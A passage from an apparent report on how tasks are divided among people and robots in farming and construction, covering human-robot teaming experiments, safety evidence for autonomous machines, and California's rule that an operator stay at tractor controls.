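A fixed list also doesn't account for changes during the day, such as a camera becoming dirty. Guevara and colleagues propose rechecking the model while the robot works, using failure probabilities that reflect the current noise in its sensor readings. Building the model and checking all three injury questions took about one second for UV-C treatment with untrained people, and about 18 seconds for carrying trays among trained pickers. That is fast enough for a check before a new assignment but far too slow for an emergency, since a person can walk more than 20 m in 18 seconds. The robot would still need an automatic stop that does not wait for the result.

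Online checking is left for future work. It is difficult because, although a noisy picture can indicate that the detector is doing badly, the detector can also miss someone in a clear picture, such as a person in a waterproof cape. The calculation would then give a low risk when the actual risk is high.

When an assignment is not on the list, the obvious fallback is to ask a person, which requires a safe state in which to wait and someone available to answer. A robot that treats plants can turn off its lamps and stand still, but one blocking a tractor's path may not be able to wait there. UV-C treatment takes place at night, when the only person available may be asleep or several miles away with only a map to look at. If nobody answers, the robot should stay stopped. The software then acts only on approval, which is one of the grades of decision authority described in the first section.

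A sensible system would use all three methods. The allocator chooses from an approved list, rechecking can only remove options from it, and a person decides about everything else. If rechecking could add assignments, one optimistic estimate could replace the engineers' work on the list. Frequent questions to the person would suggest that the list is too short. The farm should then have the missing assignment analysed properly, so that a tired supervisor does not have to judge it again every night.

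### Putting numbers on perception and behaviour

The main objection to all these analyses is that nobody knows the failure rates. Engineers can estimate how often a relay fails by testing many identical relays, but the accuracy of a detector trained on examples can vary with a person's posture. It may recognise almost everyone who stands upright and almost nobody who lies under a table of strawberries, so its average accuracy depends on how many people are in each position. Human behaviour is even harder to quantify because people adapt, and a picker who has seen the robot stop a hundred times may start stepping in front of it.

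Testing provides only limited evidence of safety. A farm needs about 300 independent encounters without a miss to show with 95% confidence that a detector misses no more than 1% of people. Consecutive frames of one person walking past do not count as separate encounters. By the same method, the farm would need three million hours without a dangerous failure, or about 340 years of continuous operation, to show that such failures occur less than once in a million hours, as performance level d requires. Changing the software or moving to another crop could make the earlier results irrelevant.

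A model can still be useful without exact inputs. Guevara and colleagues vary the probabilities to see which failures matter most. They found, for example, that failing to detect people more than 3.6 m away is not very critical when the robot carries trays, whereas losing track of someone nearby is. An engineer can also calculate the worst detector performance that would be acceptable, then test whether the real detector does better. These are good uses of such models, but the results can mislead if the range of inputs is wrong, as it may be for the visitors in the light-treatment study.

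Another option is to depend less on perception. Engineers can measure the failure rates of a lock on the tunnel door and a switch that cuts power to the lamps, and both work whether or not a visitor understands a warning. For UV-C treatment this is the better option, because nobody needs to be in the tunnel. It does not work for carrying trays, where the picker and the robot have to meet, but a light, slow robot limits the harm when detection fails.

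Farms could also use robots' logs to replace the models' assumptions about how people behave. A robot can log every stop, late detection and emergency button press, along with the assignment in force at the time. A few seasons of these logs would give better figures than those in either model. The logs would still omit people the robot never detected, so someone would have to compare a sample of the logs with separate video. They would also cover only assignments the farm has already used, which is a reason to have a supervisor in the row when introducing a new one.

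## Experiments on who should assign the tasks

If a farm leaves unusual assignments to a person, that person must be willing to decide and must know what the rest of the crew is doing. In experiments at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, people in teams of humans and robots preferred to let a robot assign the work, but they knew less about what their teammates were doing when it did.

### A Lego model and three ways to divide the work

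In *Decision-Making Authority, Team Efficiency and Human Worker Satisfaction in Mixed Human-Robot Teams*, Gombolay, Gutierrez and colleagues (2015) had volunteers work in a laboratory with a real wheeled robot and a human assistant, played by an experimenter. The team assembled a Lego model from eight kits. Each kit involved one task to fetch it and check its parts and another to build it, for a total of 16 tasks. The robot could only fetch. Only one team member could use a station at a time, and the team had to finish each kit within ten minutes of starting to fetch it.

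The 24 participants came from around a university campus. Each of them tried three arrangements, in varying order:

- The participant assigned every task.
- The participant chose their own tasks, and the robot divided the rest between itself and the assistant.
- The robot assigned every task.

The robot always decided the order of the work. Its scheduling program, Tercio, looks for an allocation that spreads the work evenly and then checks whether the tasks fit the limits on time and space.

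| Who assigned the tasks | Planning | Assembly | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participant | 315 s | 582 s | 897 s |
| Participant and robot | 108 s | 564 s | 672 s |
| Robot | 30 s | 520 s | 550 s |

The robot saved 347 seconds compared with the participant, 285 of them through faster planning. Participants planned with pen and paper and did each kind of planning only once, so practice or a better tool might have narrowed the gap. Practice clearly sped up assembly, which took 66 seconds less on average in the third trial than in the first. This was slightly more than the 62 seconds that the robot's plans saved. Varying the order kept the effect of practice from distorting the comparison.

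Participants were most willing to work with the robot again if it assigned all the tasks, and least willing if they had to assign them all themselves. The researchers had expected people to like sharing the decision best. One participant called planning for three "a headache". Another found "something soul-sucking about taking the thinking away from the workers". Some suggested that the robot should assign the tasks but let a person override it.

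The preference makes sense for this job. The researchers had asked for speed, none of the tasks was dangerous and the robot's plans were close to the best possible, so participants lost little by giving up control. A construction worker may care about things besides speed, such as a bad knee or a slope that looks unstable.

### A person in the robot's place

Gombolay and colleagues repeated the experiment with a human co-leader who fetched kits at the robot's pace. The co-leader pretended to plan on paper, but Tercio produced the schedule. Planning times followed the same pattern, at 220, 106 and 30 seconds, but participants cared much less about who assigned the tasks. Their ratings differed significantly between the arrangements on only two questions, both about the team's performance.

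When participants chose only their own tasks, those with a robot co-leader took on about 12% more work than Tercio would have given them, while those with a human co-leader took on about 11% less. The researchers suggest the extra work might be a novelty effect. If it lasts, letting workers choose their own tasks could leave them more tired, which would matter more if they were handling bags of cement instead of the experiment's kits.

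### What people stopped noticing

Situation awareness means perceiving what is going on, understanding it and anticipating what will happen next. In *Computational design of mixed-initiative human–robot teaming that considers human factors*, Gombolay, Bair and colleagues (2017) tested it with the same kind of Lego job. Twenty people from a local university, with an average age of 19.5, each worked under one of the three arrangements. They had three minutes to study the schedule before work began. After about 200 seconds of work, an experimenter stopped them without warning and asked what each team member was doing, had done and would do.

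The score counts both wrong and missing answers. If the assistant was building kit A and the participant answered kit D, that counts as two errors, one for naming D and one for omitting A.

| Who assigned the tasks | Errors about current tasks | Errors about completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Participant | 1.00 | 3.38 |
| Participant and robot | 0.67 | 6.67 |
| Robot | 2.13 | 7.88 |

For current tasks, only the difference between the robot's plan and the shared plan was statistically significant, and for completed tasks, only the difference between the robot's plan and the participant's plan was. Each arrangement averaged fewer than seven people, so the sizes of these effects are uncertain. When the robot assigned the work, participants were also less confident that they knew what their teammates were doing. This is mildly reassuring, because someone who knows they have lost track can ask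 before approving a change.

The test measured memory and did not include a deliberately bad assignment to see who would notice it. One question asked who would do the remaining tasks if the robot dropped out, which is closer to a problem a foreman would face, but the paper does not analyze the answers.

Two further experiments, with 18 people each, examined what makes people like an allocation. Participants rated the team more highly when the robot gave them the kind of task they preferred and kept them busy. When it did both, they felt more strongly that the team had worked as fast as possible, although all the schedules took about the same time. Workers' satisfaction is therefore weak evidence that an allocation is efficient, and may well be weak evidence that it is safe. The researchers add that people in tiring jobs might prefer more idle time than these students did.

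Gombolay and colleagues recommend that a person keep the main authority over assigning tasks if they will probably have to step in, or if a mistake caused by poor awareness would have serious consequences. Otherwise, the robot can assign the work. By this rule, most construction sites should leave the decision with a person, since plans change often and a mistake can kill someone. Sharing the decision is a reasonable compromise. In the 2015 experiment, it took about two minutes longer than leaving everything to the robot.

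### Factory workers and free choice

Experienced workers gave a different answer from the students. Schmidbauer, Zafari and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Study on Workers’ Preferences in Human–Robot Task Assignment*, set up a real robot arm for an assembly job from a small electronics manufacturer and recruited 25 shop-floor workers. The workers preferred to assign the tasks themselves rather than follow a fixed division, and were more satisfied with the result. They tended to give the robot manual tasks and keep the ones that required thought.

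Experience may explain part of the difference, and so may the study designs. The factory workers divided tasks between themselves and one robot by moving them on a screen, while the students planned for three team members on paper. The alternatives also differed. The students gave up control to a program that planned around their measured speed, whereas the workers compared their choices with a division that someone had fixed beforehand. People may want control when it takes little effort and the alternative plan offers no particular advantage.

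The tangram experiment by Merlo and colleagues, described in the section on language models, also favoured letting people choose. It provides some evidence about how aware people are of the way tasks are assigned. When a screen told people which piece to place, only 31% could identify what the assignments depended on, 38% could not understand the logic, and about 30% had paid no attention to it. The software used a simple rule, mostly giving people the nearest available piece.

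The one participant who preferred this version did not understand how the robot assigned tasks, but trusted it because it seemed to be optimising the teamwork. This over-reliance was harmless in the experiment, but on a building site it could lead someone to accept a task beside a moving excavator, assuming the software had accounted for the danger.

Letting operators choose their work does not improve awareness in every role. *Improving Human Performance Using Mixed Granularity of Control in Multi-Human Multi-Robot Interaction* (2019) compared two operators who could choose their work with two in fixed roles. With free choice, the operator whose fixed role was transporting objects reported concentrating more and taking in more information. The operator whose fixed role was placing the objects reported about the same awareness either way. The operators rated themselves, and their ratings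 may differ from what they actually noticed.

### Learning what to give a robot

Most participants in these experiments had little time to find out what the robot did well. *Human Decisions for Robot Integration* (2020) studied how people's choices change with experience. Twelve people with no experience of such robots followed a building plan four times, each time deciding which tasks to do themselves and which to give the robot. The tasks involved different amounts of transport and measuring.

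Participants had no coherent strategy, but they adapted their choices to the robot and significantly reduced the total time within the four rounds. Schmidbauer and colleagues report that people who said in interviews that they would rather give the robot tasks with many measurements had actually given it the task with the fewest.

Part of the improvement may have come from practice at building, as in the Lego experiment. To measure the effect of practice, researchers could have a second group repeat the job with a fixed division of work. The result is still a reason to let a new crew try several divisions on a safe practice job before software learns their preferences. Software that learned from the first round might preserve choices the workers would soon have abandoned.

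The interviews also suggest that the preferences workers state can differ from the choices they make. A planner that relies on these preferences should therefore let workers correct the resulting plan as well as the preferences.

### Trials of construction work

Construction adds heat, noise and the risk of falling. Purdue University's *Human-Robot Teaming* describes two experiments that reproduce some of these conditions by combining virtual scenes with physical objects.

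In the roofing experiment, participants wore a harness and nailed real asphalt shingles to a sloping platform in a chamber with a heat index of 107°F (42°C). A headset showed them a virtual building site and a drone that inspected their work, delivered messages and asked about their progress. In the bricklaying experiment, participants held physical tools while working with a robot and virtual bricks. A virtual drone brought mortar and change orders, and the researchers once programmed it to fly into the participant to see how a malfunction affected trust.

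The researchers recorded eye movements, brain activity, heart rate and skin conductance, and asked participants how much they trusted the technology. Woei-Chyi Chang, who worked on the experiments, warns that pressure to produce can make workers trust a machine too much or pay too little attention to it. Purdue's account doesn't include the number of participants or any measured results, so it offers little evidence of how common these problems are.

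Neither experiment compared ways of assigning tasks. The roofing set-up would suit such a test well, though, because participants would receive messages about new assignments while hot, holding a hammer and trying not to slip. A virtual drone also lets researchers study a collision without injuring anyone, but participants know it can't hurt them and may take more risks than they would on a real roof.

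*Human-Robot Collaboration Levels in Construction* (2024) looked at mental workload in bricklaying with small ground robots. Different groups shared a space with the robot (coexistence), cooperated with it or collaborated closely with it. Close collaboration may have made the work less physically demanding. Mental demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and people's ratings of their own performance did not differ significantly between the groups. The experiment could have missed a small increase in the attention that closer collaboration requires, but the results suggest that mental workload depends on more than how closely a person and a robot work together.

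Research cited in *Sociotechnical considerations on developing human robot teaming solutions for construction* (Ang, Sankaran and Liu, 2024) found that automation reduced people's perceived workload but increased the mental load of monitoring. A worker who no longer lifts blocks may therefore have less attention left for checking task assignments than a manager expects.

*The Effect of Critical Factors on Team Performance of Human–Robot Collaboration* (2025) surveyed 548 construction practitioners and related team performance to three human abilities (operating skill, decision-making and learning) and two properties of the robot (what it can do and how easy it is to operate). All five were associated with better performance, and the association was stronger for each human ability when the robot was more capable or easier to use. The link between human ability and the robot's capabilities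 was even stronger on complex tasks.

The survey recommends pairing highly skilled workers with the most capable robots for complex jobs. A planner that treats workers as interchangeable cannot match them to robots by skill. But a survey of opinions cannot show that changing the pairs would improve the work. Good teams may rate their robots more highly because the job went well.

### Time, knowledge and standing

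When software assigns the work, a right of veto protects people only if someone has the time, knowledge and standing to use it.

In the Lego experiments, participants needed almost two minutes just to choose their own tasks. When they had three minutes to study a schedule that the robot had made, they still averaged about two errors about what three team members were doing a few minutes later. The 30-second veto delay in the first section's example would therefore be long enough to reject only an obviously absurd order.

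Staying informed gets harder as the software improves. If 99 of 100 proposals are good, checking them seems like wasted effort, and the person may stop checking before the bad one arrives. *Networked Humanoid Intelligence* (2026), a review, notes that more automation may encourage this complacency, and that supervising more robots adds to workload and can reduce awareness. It also describes software that used eye tracking and behaviour to estimate whether an operator's awareness was high or low. The software was right 74% of the time in a simulated task with two robots. That might be accurate enough for prompting the operator to look again, but it would be a poor basis for deciding whether their approval counts.

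Workers have standing if they can say no without suffering for it. A veto button on the foreman's tablet does not help a seasonal picker or a subcontractor's labourer, who may not know whom to tell or may fear losing the next day's work. A foreman who is behind schedule also has a reason to accept a faster plan.

Software can help by choosing who should handle a problem. *Human-in-the-Loop Failure Recovery with Adaptive Task Allocation* (2026) tested software that assigned robots' failures to local and remote operators who were also solving Sudoku puzzles. The average failure lasted 258 seconds, compared with 313 under random assignment, and the team resolved 85% of failures in time, up from 69%. The operators solved puzzles at the same rate under both methods.

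Random assignment is a weak baseline, and an experienced dispatcher might have done as well as the software. Even with the better assignments, remote operators succeeded only 55% of the time. This is another reason for software to act only with approval when the person deciding is off site.

### Designs that keep people involved

Several designs try to keep the speed of automatic allocation without making people passive. The evidence for them is uneven.

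| Design | What it allows | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Adjustable division | A worker moves tasks between themselves and the robot before each run | 25 factory workers preferred it to a fixed division |
| Free choice | A worker takes any available task and the robot takes another | 12 of 14 people preferred it in the tangram experiment |
| Several plans | A worker picks one or asks for another | In the remote test of vineyard plans, 71% of 21 people did not accept the first proposal |
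| Reasons with each assignment | A worker can check the logic | Merlo and colleagues found poor understanding of a system's logic but did not test explanations as a remedy |
| Approval for risky changes | Routine changes go ahead and a person decides the rest | A related method directs attention to robots in trouble, but does not assign work to people |
| Refusal without penalty | A worker declines a task and keeps their pay and standing | Strawberry pickers could decline a robot's help, which is easier than declining an assigned task |

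A choice among plans helps only if the plans differ in ways that matter to the worker. Schmidbauer and colleagues describe a tool that shows the next possible assignments and can rank them by time, cost, physical strain or the worker's preferences. The York vineyard planner produces 25 plans that all give the same tasks to the same people, so a foreman could not move anyone out of danger by choosing a different plan. On a busy site, two or three plans that expose different people to different hazards would be more useful than a long list.

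Reasons take less time to read than a full schedule. A message to a truck driver might say, "Go to pile two because truck four has broken down. You will cross the excavator's route twice." The second sentence matters more, because the driver may know that the crossing is flooded. The driver can't check a general statement that the plan is efficient. Explanations can also create false confidence, as with the language model whose well-written answers could pass validation despite a serious error.

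Asking for approval every time soon becomes a burden. Merlo and colleagues discuss an augmented reality system in which the user accepts or rejects each proposed assignment, and they warn that constant confirmation interrupts the work and becomes tedious. Suppose software changes an assignment every ten minutes. Over an eight-hour shift that makes 48 changes, and two minutes for each would take up 96 minutes, a fifth of the shift. If only six changes bring someone closer to a machine or leave a machine unsupervised, reviewing those takes 12 minutes. (These numbers are invented.)

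The saving depends on the software recognising which changes are risky. If it misses one in ten, about three risky changes a week would go ahead without review. The software should therefore use broad, easily checked rules, such as requiring approval whenever a person changes zone, machine or role. *Networked Humanoid Intelligence* describes a similar idea, Fleet-DAgger, in which people attend first to robots that have broken down, are unsure what to do or are in a riskier situation. An allocator would also have to consider the risk to people, even when every robot is working normally.

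Letting people choose their own tasks avoids the veto problem, because nobody assigns them a task they then have to reject. This worked in the experiment with tangram pieces, where any choice was safe. But a worker who chooses to inspect a trench may walk into a machine's path, so the robot has to give way and some places have to stay closed whatever anyone chooses.

A right to refuse is the only one of these designs that gives the decision to the person in danger. For it to work, employers have to keep refusals from affecting pay or performance records. That is difficult with piece rates, since a picker who turns down a task may lose income while waiting for another. Paying for the waiting time would remove the penalty but give people a reason to refuse dull work. Limiting paid refusals, except those made on safety grounds, would discourage that.

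The software also needs a rule for what happens after someone refuses a task as unsafe. If it offers the task to someone else, dangerous jobs will tend to go to the people who find it hardest to refuse, such as new or temporary workers. The review of humanoid robots describes an experiment with 51 participants in which a robot arm estimated how willing each person was to change their goal. This improved performance while trust stayed high. An allocator with the same ability could learn who gives in most easily and send them the unpopular tasks. To prevent this, the software should hold a task refused as unsafe until another person has checked the place and the machine.

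## California's rule that an operator stay at the controls

In the experiments in the previous section, a person or a program could give any task to anyone able to do it. On Californian farms, state law limits that choice. Section 3441(b) of the state's workplace safety rules requires self-propelled farm equipment to "have an operator stationed at the vehicular controls" whenever it moves under its own power (quoted in Precision Farming Dealer). A farm that sends a driverless tractor along a row of pickers breaks this rule, however good the tractor's sensors are.

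Hampton's *California to Revisit Ban on Driverless Tractors* dates the rule to 1977. Agri-Pulse, a farm news service, reports that it was aimed at rollovers and at jumping off moving machines, which killed or injured field workers. A driver who stays in the seat also watches for people ahead. Without a driver, nobody is on board to jump or be crushed, but people on foot may be in more danger unless the machine's sensors detect them as well as a driver does.

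### What the rule allows

The rule has a narrow exception for machines that follow a furrow. The operator may stay off the machine if it travels at no more than 2 miles per hour, the controls are within 10 feet and easy to reach, and the operator can see the machine's course and any workers nearby.

The way the state enforces the rule also allows some driverless work. Cal/OSHA, the state's workplace safety agency, protects employees, and it confirmed in an August 2024 memo that driverless machines may work where no employee can enter the danger zone.

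| Work | May it go ahead? |
|---|---|
| A person drives a tractor that pulls bins past a picking crew | Yes |
| A furrow-guided machine moves at 2 mph with its operator beside the controls | Yes |
| Driverless sprayers treat an orchard that workers cannot enter | Yes |
| A driverless tractor pulls bins past a picking crew | No, unless the state grants an exemption |
| A driverless tractor works in an empty field, and someone comes to mend a pipe | Only while that person stays out of the danger zone |

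The rule therefore limits how a foreman or software can divide the work. Either a person is at the controls, or the machine runs when nobody is there. The last row shows how reassigning work can make a lawful job unlawful even if the tractor stays the same.

Spraying fits the second arrangement well because the chemicals already keep people away. Western Livestock Journal's *CA to revisit ban on driverless tractors* describes driverless orchard sprayers from GUSS, a company in Fresno County. One person sits in a pickup at the edge of the field and watches up to eight sprayers on a laptop. At the Naruse Dam, each supervisor has fewer than five machines on average. The GUSS supervisor can manage more only as long as the orchard is empty, because someone watching eight machines may not notice a worker walking in.

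Harvesting does not fit, because the pickers have to be there. It is less clear whether a driverless grain cart fits. The combine driver works a few metres from the tractor but inside a cab, so a farmer would need to know whether Cal/OSHA counts the cab as part of the danger zone. The tractor would also have to stop before the person who takes over the cart at the truck approaches on foot.

### Two refusals and one experiment

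Cal/OSHA enforces the rules, but a separate body, the Occupational Safety and Health Standards Board, writes them. Anyone may petition the Board for a change, and it has six months to decide.

In November 2018, the Association of Equipment Manufacturers (AEM) petitioned for farms to be allowed to use driverless equipment as long as they followed the manufacturer's instructions. One alternative was a variance, an official exemption from a rule, but each farmer would have needed to request one, according to the safety magazine ISHN. The Occupational Safety and Health Standards Board (2019) refused the petition in May 2019. Cal/OSHA had visited two sites that used related technology and found very little data to establish a safety record.

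Monarch Tractor, a Californian maker of electric tractors that can work with or without a driver, tried again in December 2021, proposing much more detailed conditions. Each tractor model would first work for up to 500 hours or a year with an operator on board. It would then work another 500 hours, across all four seasons, with nobody on board. During this second stage, a remote operator on site would receive an alert whenever the tractor detected an obstacle. The tractor would also need emergency stop buttons on both sides and at the rear, and would have to stop before anyone came within 7 feet.

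Cal/OSHA replied that there was too little data to show that such a tractor was as safe as one with a human operator. Staff of the Occupational Safety and Health Standards Board recommended setting up an advisory committee, but the Board thought even that was premature. It rejected the petition in June 2022 by four votes to three.

By then Cal/OSHA had given Monarch a temporary experimental variance, and the Board expected the experiment to provide some of the missing evidence. A union appealed the variance, and the appeal ended in a settlement. No workers were in the fields where the tractors ran, so although the experiment could show whether a tractor stayed on its route, it could not show whether one would stop for a picker, which was the main question.

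In November 2024, the Board told its staff to set up the committee it had rejected two years earlier. The 26 members included growers, manufacturers, unions, academics and state officials. They met online in March 2025, in person in May and at a field demonstration in Salinas that summer. The committee's work came back to the Board in November 2025. That same month, Monarch, still the only company to have gone through the variance process, laid off staff.

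### Why the evidence is missing

The committee found almost no data on injuries involving driverless tractors, in California or abroad. Agri-Pulse attributes this largely to accident reports that do not distinguish driverless tractors from ordinary ones. The data may improve, because the American system for classifying injuries has recently changed to identify farm robots and autonomous machines, according to Shutske's presentation at the committee's first meeting, *Evidence of Safety in Autonomous and Highly-Automated Agricultural Machines*.

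Better reporting will not help much while the machines work alone. The Board will not relax the rule without evidence that the machines are safe around workers, but collecting that evidence would require running them near workers, which the rule prevents. Michael Miiller of the California Association of Winegrape Growers raised this problem at the March meeting and, as Agri-Pulse reported, asked whether evidence from trials in other states could be used instead.

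Shutske replied that the source of the data did not matter as long as people trusted them. He cited Carnegie Mellon University research on close calls and successful stops by automated tractors in a Florida orange grove. But such data would apply best to similar work, and an orange grove with few people in it is not much like a lettuce field with a crew of 30.

Igino Cafiero of John Deere proposed adding simulations. These can test a sensor in thousands of encounters, including ones too dangerous to stage with real people. They are less useful for predicting how people will behave after working for a month beside a machine that has always stopped for them.

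California has had at least one small trial with both robots and workers, during a strawberry harvest near Lompoc in 2020. The researchers measured picking time, not safety, but they had to stop a robot near a picker a couple of times. We may learn more about safety from those stops than from months of work in an empty vineyard.

### What hours of operation leave out

Manufacturers often present their safety record as a number of hours or acres without an injury. The Center for Digital Agriculture's *Safety for Emerging Robotics and Autonomous Agriculture (SAFER AG) Workshop* (2024) cites more than 500 autonomous machines with over 350,000 hours of use across 40 countries. The announcement of the Center's *SAFER AG Workshop* (2026) reports that driverless tractor fleets farmed over a million acres in North America in spring 2026, three times as many as in 2025.

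These numbers show that the technology is spreading, but they are weak evidence of safety. In 2024, American farming, forestry and fishing had about one death for every 9.6 million hours worked. At that rate, 350,000 hours would have only about a 4% chance of including a death from any cause. A record without deaths would therefore be likely even if the machines were several times as dangerous as ordinary farm work.

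Monarch's proposed trial was far shorter. If a tractor ran for 1,000 hours without a close call, the true rate could still be as high as three per 1,000 hours at 95% confidence, or about one a month for a tractor that works ten hours a day.

Shutske and his colleagues argue in a 2025 paper on farm robot safety that operating hours are only a start. They also want to know what the machine encountered, how its safety functions performed, and the conditions in which close calls and successful stops happened. Suppose one tractor works 500 hours in an empty field in clear weather. Another works 500 hours around a crew, often in dust or at dusk, and stops properly for 199 of the 200 people who cross its path. Only the second tractor's record lets a regulator estimate how often the system fails, even though the first tractor's record is cleaner.

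How often a machine encounters people also determines how long its trial needs to be. A tractor in an empty field would never reach the 300 encounters mentioned in the section on fruit pickers, but a carrier that encountered 50 people a day could reach that number in six working days, if the encounters were different enough to count as independent.

### Recording near misses

A near miss is an event that could have hurt someone but did not. Near misses are much more common than injuries, so a regulator can learn from them sooner if companies report them.

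Monarch's petition would have discouraged this. A tractor could move to the next stage only if there had been no close calls, so reporting them honestly rather than vaguely could have delayed the product. A better rule would require a minimum number of recorded encounters and base progress to the next stage on how the machine handled them, including the bad ones. It would also need a common definition of an encounter. If one company counts only people within a metre and another counts everyone within 5 metres, the more careful company's machine will appear more dangerous.

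Shutske and his colleagues suggest pooling anonymous records by type of work and type of sensor, such as laser scanners on tractors that till soil. This would help small companies, which cannot collect enough encounters alone. But Yancy Yap, a senior safety engineer at Cal/OSHA, told the committee that a machine may combine sensors from several manufacturers, and that regulators have to consider how the sensors work together. A scanner that performs well on one tractor may be mounted too high on another, or connected to slower brakes. Pooled records can reveal a weak type of sensor, but approving a machine would still require testing it.

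Someone also has to read the records, and Emily Bryson, a scientist at the state's pesticide regulator, warned that state agencies lack the capacity to filter so much data, which may be almost obsolete by the time it reaches them. A short report on each close call, with the distance, the speed and a few seconds of video, would be far more manageable than raw sensor data. Inspectors could ask for the full data when a report looked wrong.

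### Starting with small machines

In its 2024 memo, Cal/OSHA explained the current rule and proposed how driverless machines might begin to work around people. The first machines would have to weigh less than 500 pounds (227 kg), have less than 20 horsepower and travel at less than 2 mph (0.9 m/s). They would have bumpers and record near misses.

The idea is sound because a small, slow robot that fails to detect someone is more likely to bruise than kill them, so a trial can measure how often detection fails without exposing people to unacceptable risk. The bumper can also log contact with people the camera missed.

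The limits match the danger less well. A moving machine's energy is half its mass times the square of its speed, so speed matters more than weight.

| Machine | Weight | Speed | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the memo's limits | 227 kg | 0.9 m/s | 91 J |
| Lompoc strawberry carrier, empty | 50 kg | 1.5 m/s | 56 J |
| 900-pound vineyard robot, if limited to 2 mph | 408 kg | 0.9 m/s | 163 J |
| Tractor of 2 tonnes at 8 mph (invented example) | 2,000 kg | 3.6 m/s | about 12,800 J |

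The strawberry carrier would fail the test because it travels at 3.4 mph, although it would hit someone with less energy than a machine that barely passes. A limit on energy would fix this, but it would have to be combined with a limit on force, because even a slow robot can injure a person by pushing them against a trellis post. The bumper has to cut the power quickly enough to prevent that.

The power limit adds little protection against being pushed. To use all 20 horsepower at 2 mph, a 500-pound robot would have to push with a force of more than seven times its weight, and its wheels would slip long before it reached that force. Power matters more when it drives a mower blade or another attached tool, because a bumper does not make those tools safe.

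In 2026, growers are already using vineyard robots that weigh about 900 pounds, nearly twice the weight limit. Coryell (2026), in *Safety standards could be preventing greater safety in Mendocino County’s vineyards*, reports on autonomous machines that organic vineyards can use to fight disease with ultraviolet lamps instead of spray.

A weight limit would not protect people from a robot's ultraviolet lamps. The British safety analysis of the Thorvald robot assumed that its lamps could injure people up to 7 m away, including in the next row. A 400-pound version could meet all three proposed limits and carry a bumper, but its lamps would be just as harmful to the eyes. The robot should treat the vines when nobody is there, which the current rule already allows if the grower can keep employees out. The proposed limits make more sense for robots that carry trays or tow small carts, because their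 main danger is a collision.

The limits are far too low for most commercial machines. Cal-OSHA Reporter's *Flash Report* gives speeds of 8 to 12 mph for commercial models and notes that farms in other states already use equipment well beyond the proposed limits. Small robots would also provide only part of the evidence needed for a tractor. They could show how pickers behave around a machine, and perhaps how well a sensor works among leaves. But a tractor needs to detect people much further away, and people may well keep a greater distance from it.

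### Four options and the arguments over them

In November 2025, the Board's staff set out four options, which Agri-Pulse describes. Each would produce different evidence.

| Option | What would happen | Evidence about people near machines |
|---|---|---|
| Small machines first | Only light, slow, low-powered machines could work in fields with people | Some, from machines where a failure should do little harm |
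| Supervised testing | A safety driver or nearby observer would be present during tests | Direct evidence, including how often the person had to intervene |
| Approval before sale | Cal/OSHA would review each machine, and companies would promptly report accidents and near misses | Mostly after approval |
| No new rule | Companies could still apply for variances | Only if a variance allowed workers nearby |

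Supervised testing does most to break the circle, because a person can stop the machine while it works around a real crew. The staff based it loosely on California's staged approach to autonomous cars. AEM objects in *California Advocacy* (2025) that the stages could take close to a decade and that the framework was developed for vehicles on public roads. That is a good reason to shorten the stages, but not to drop the observer. The observer would need to have few other duties and a stop control within reach, since an alert on a laptop at the field's edge may come too late.

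Manufacturers and investors also worry about delays. Connie Bowen, whose firm Farmhand Ventures invests in farm technology, told the Board that young companies raise money on 18-month timelines and would fail if they had to wait a year or more for permits. Karen Carte of Agtonomy preferred no new rule to the other three options. Her company makes a driverless platform and applied for an experimental variance in January 2025. Miiller thought hundreds of applications would overwhelm Cal/OSHA, and he asked for an interim period in which machines could run while California collected its own data.

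Growers argue for driverless tractors on grounds of safety as well as cost. Larry Jacobs, who grows organic vegetables on the Central Coast, said that the tractors had reduced back-breaking work and that his staff loved them. Machines that spray by themselves keep workers away from chemicals and spare them from wearing protective suits. Growers also face a shortage of workers, and Western Growers, another trade association, points to high minimum wages and overtime costs, according to Agri-Pulse.

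Bryan Little of the California Farm Bureau calls the situation "absurd" because the ban covers farms but not parks or roadsides, where similar equipment already runs without a rider. He wants farms to be allowed to use any machine that meets international safety standards. The main one, ISO 18497, sets general principles, and the Board's staff noted that the 2018 edition contained no specific benchmarks. A picker therefore could not learn from a tractor's compliance how often it fails to detect people. Driverless mowers could be another source of evidence. If they already work around people on Californian campuses and sports fields, their owners could share records of close calls without any change to the farm rule.

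Rob Carrion, who represents the union Operating Engineers Local 3 and sat on the committee, argued that more information about incidents and near misses would lead to better decisions. Shutske's position is similar. The disagreement is about whether the information should come before machines work around people or while they do. Workers have good reason to want it first, because they bear most of the danger if the sensors fail, while the grower gains from a faster harvest.

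Unions are also concerned about jobs. Cal-OSHA Reporter argues that automation means fewer farmworkers in the field and so fewer heat illnesses and injuries. The total could well fall, but partly because people had lost their work. Showing that the job had become safer for those who remained would require an injury rate per hour worked near the machines.

Hernan Hernandez of the California Farmworker Foundation has instead asked for farmworkers to have more say in the design of the machines and to be trained to operate and repair them. In remarks from 2022 that Shutske quoted to the committee, he said that farmworkers know the terrain and the work from decades of experience. They could also improve the evidence from detection tests by helping to plan them, since a picker knows where people crouch to drink, nap or look for a dropped knife, and an engineer may not.

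### Attempts to change the rule in 2026

The Board considered the staff's report on 20 November 2025 but did not choose an option, and the rule stayed as it was. AEM says the Board declined to vote and sent the committee back to find a faster solution. But Agri-Pulse reports that the chair, Joe Alioto, called the report purely informational, and the agenda listed it among the reports, not the items for decision.

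Farm groups then turned to the legislature. California Farm Bureau's *Labor Budget Trailer Bill Reprieves Sheep and Goats* (2026) describes a compromise between farm employers and legislative leaders. It would have allowed driverless equipment across the state's farms and required reports on its use, on any injuries or incidents and on any workers it displaced. The legislature left the compromise out of the employment bill it passed on 31 August 2026. The Farm Bureau tentatively blames union opposition. The reporting requirement could have produced the statewide records that both sides say they need.

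The Board has moved slowly since then. The September agenda of the Occupational Safety and Health Standards Board (2026) had no item on driverless farm equipment. In October the Board invited employers and unions to discuss how it handles petitions, variances and advisory committees in general. It scheduled a new online stakeholder meeting on farm machines for 1 December. Its *Notice of Advisory Committee Meetings* lists this as a first meeting and the sections of the rules as still to be determined. The Board must give 45 days' notice of a hearing on any rule change, so a proposal from that meeting could not reach a hearing before mid-January 2027.

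The limit on which jobs supervisors and growers may give to a driverless machine has not changed in the eight years since the first petition. By comparison, a supervisor can stop a tractor in seconds, and a grower can change a crew's jobs in minutes.

### Australia's code of practice

Australia leaves more of the decision to farmers. Its grain growers and machinery manufacturers have a voluntary code of practice for field machines with autonomous functions, in addition to general workplace safety law. The code does not require an operator at the controls. Under the code, manufacturers and farmers manage safety through risk assessment, control of the area where the machine works, training and emergency planning.

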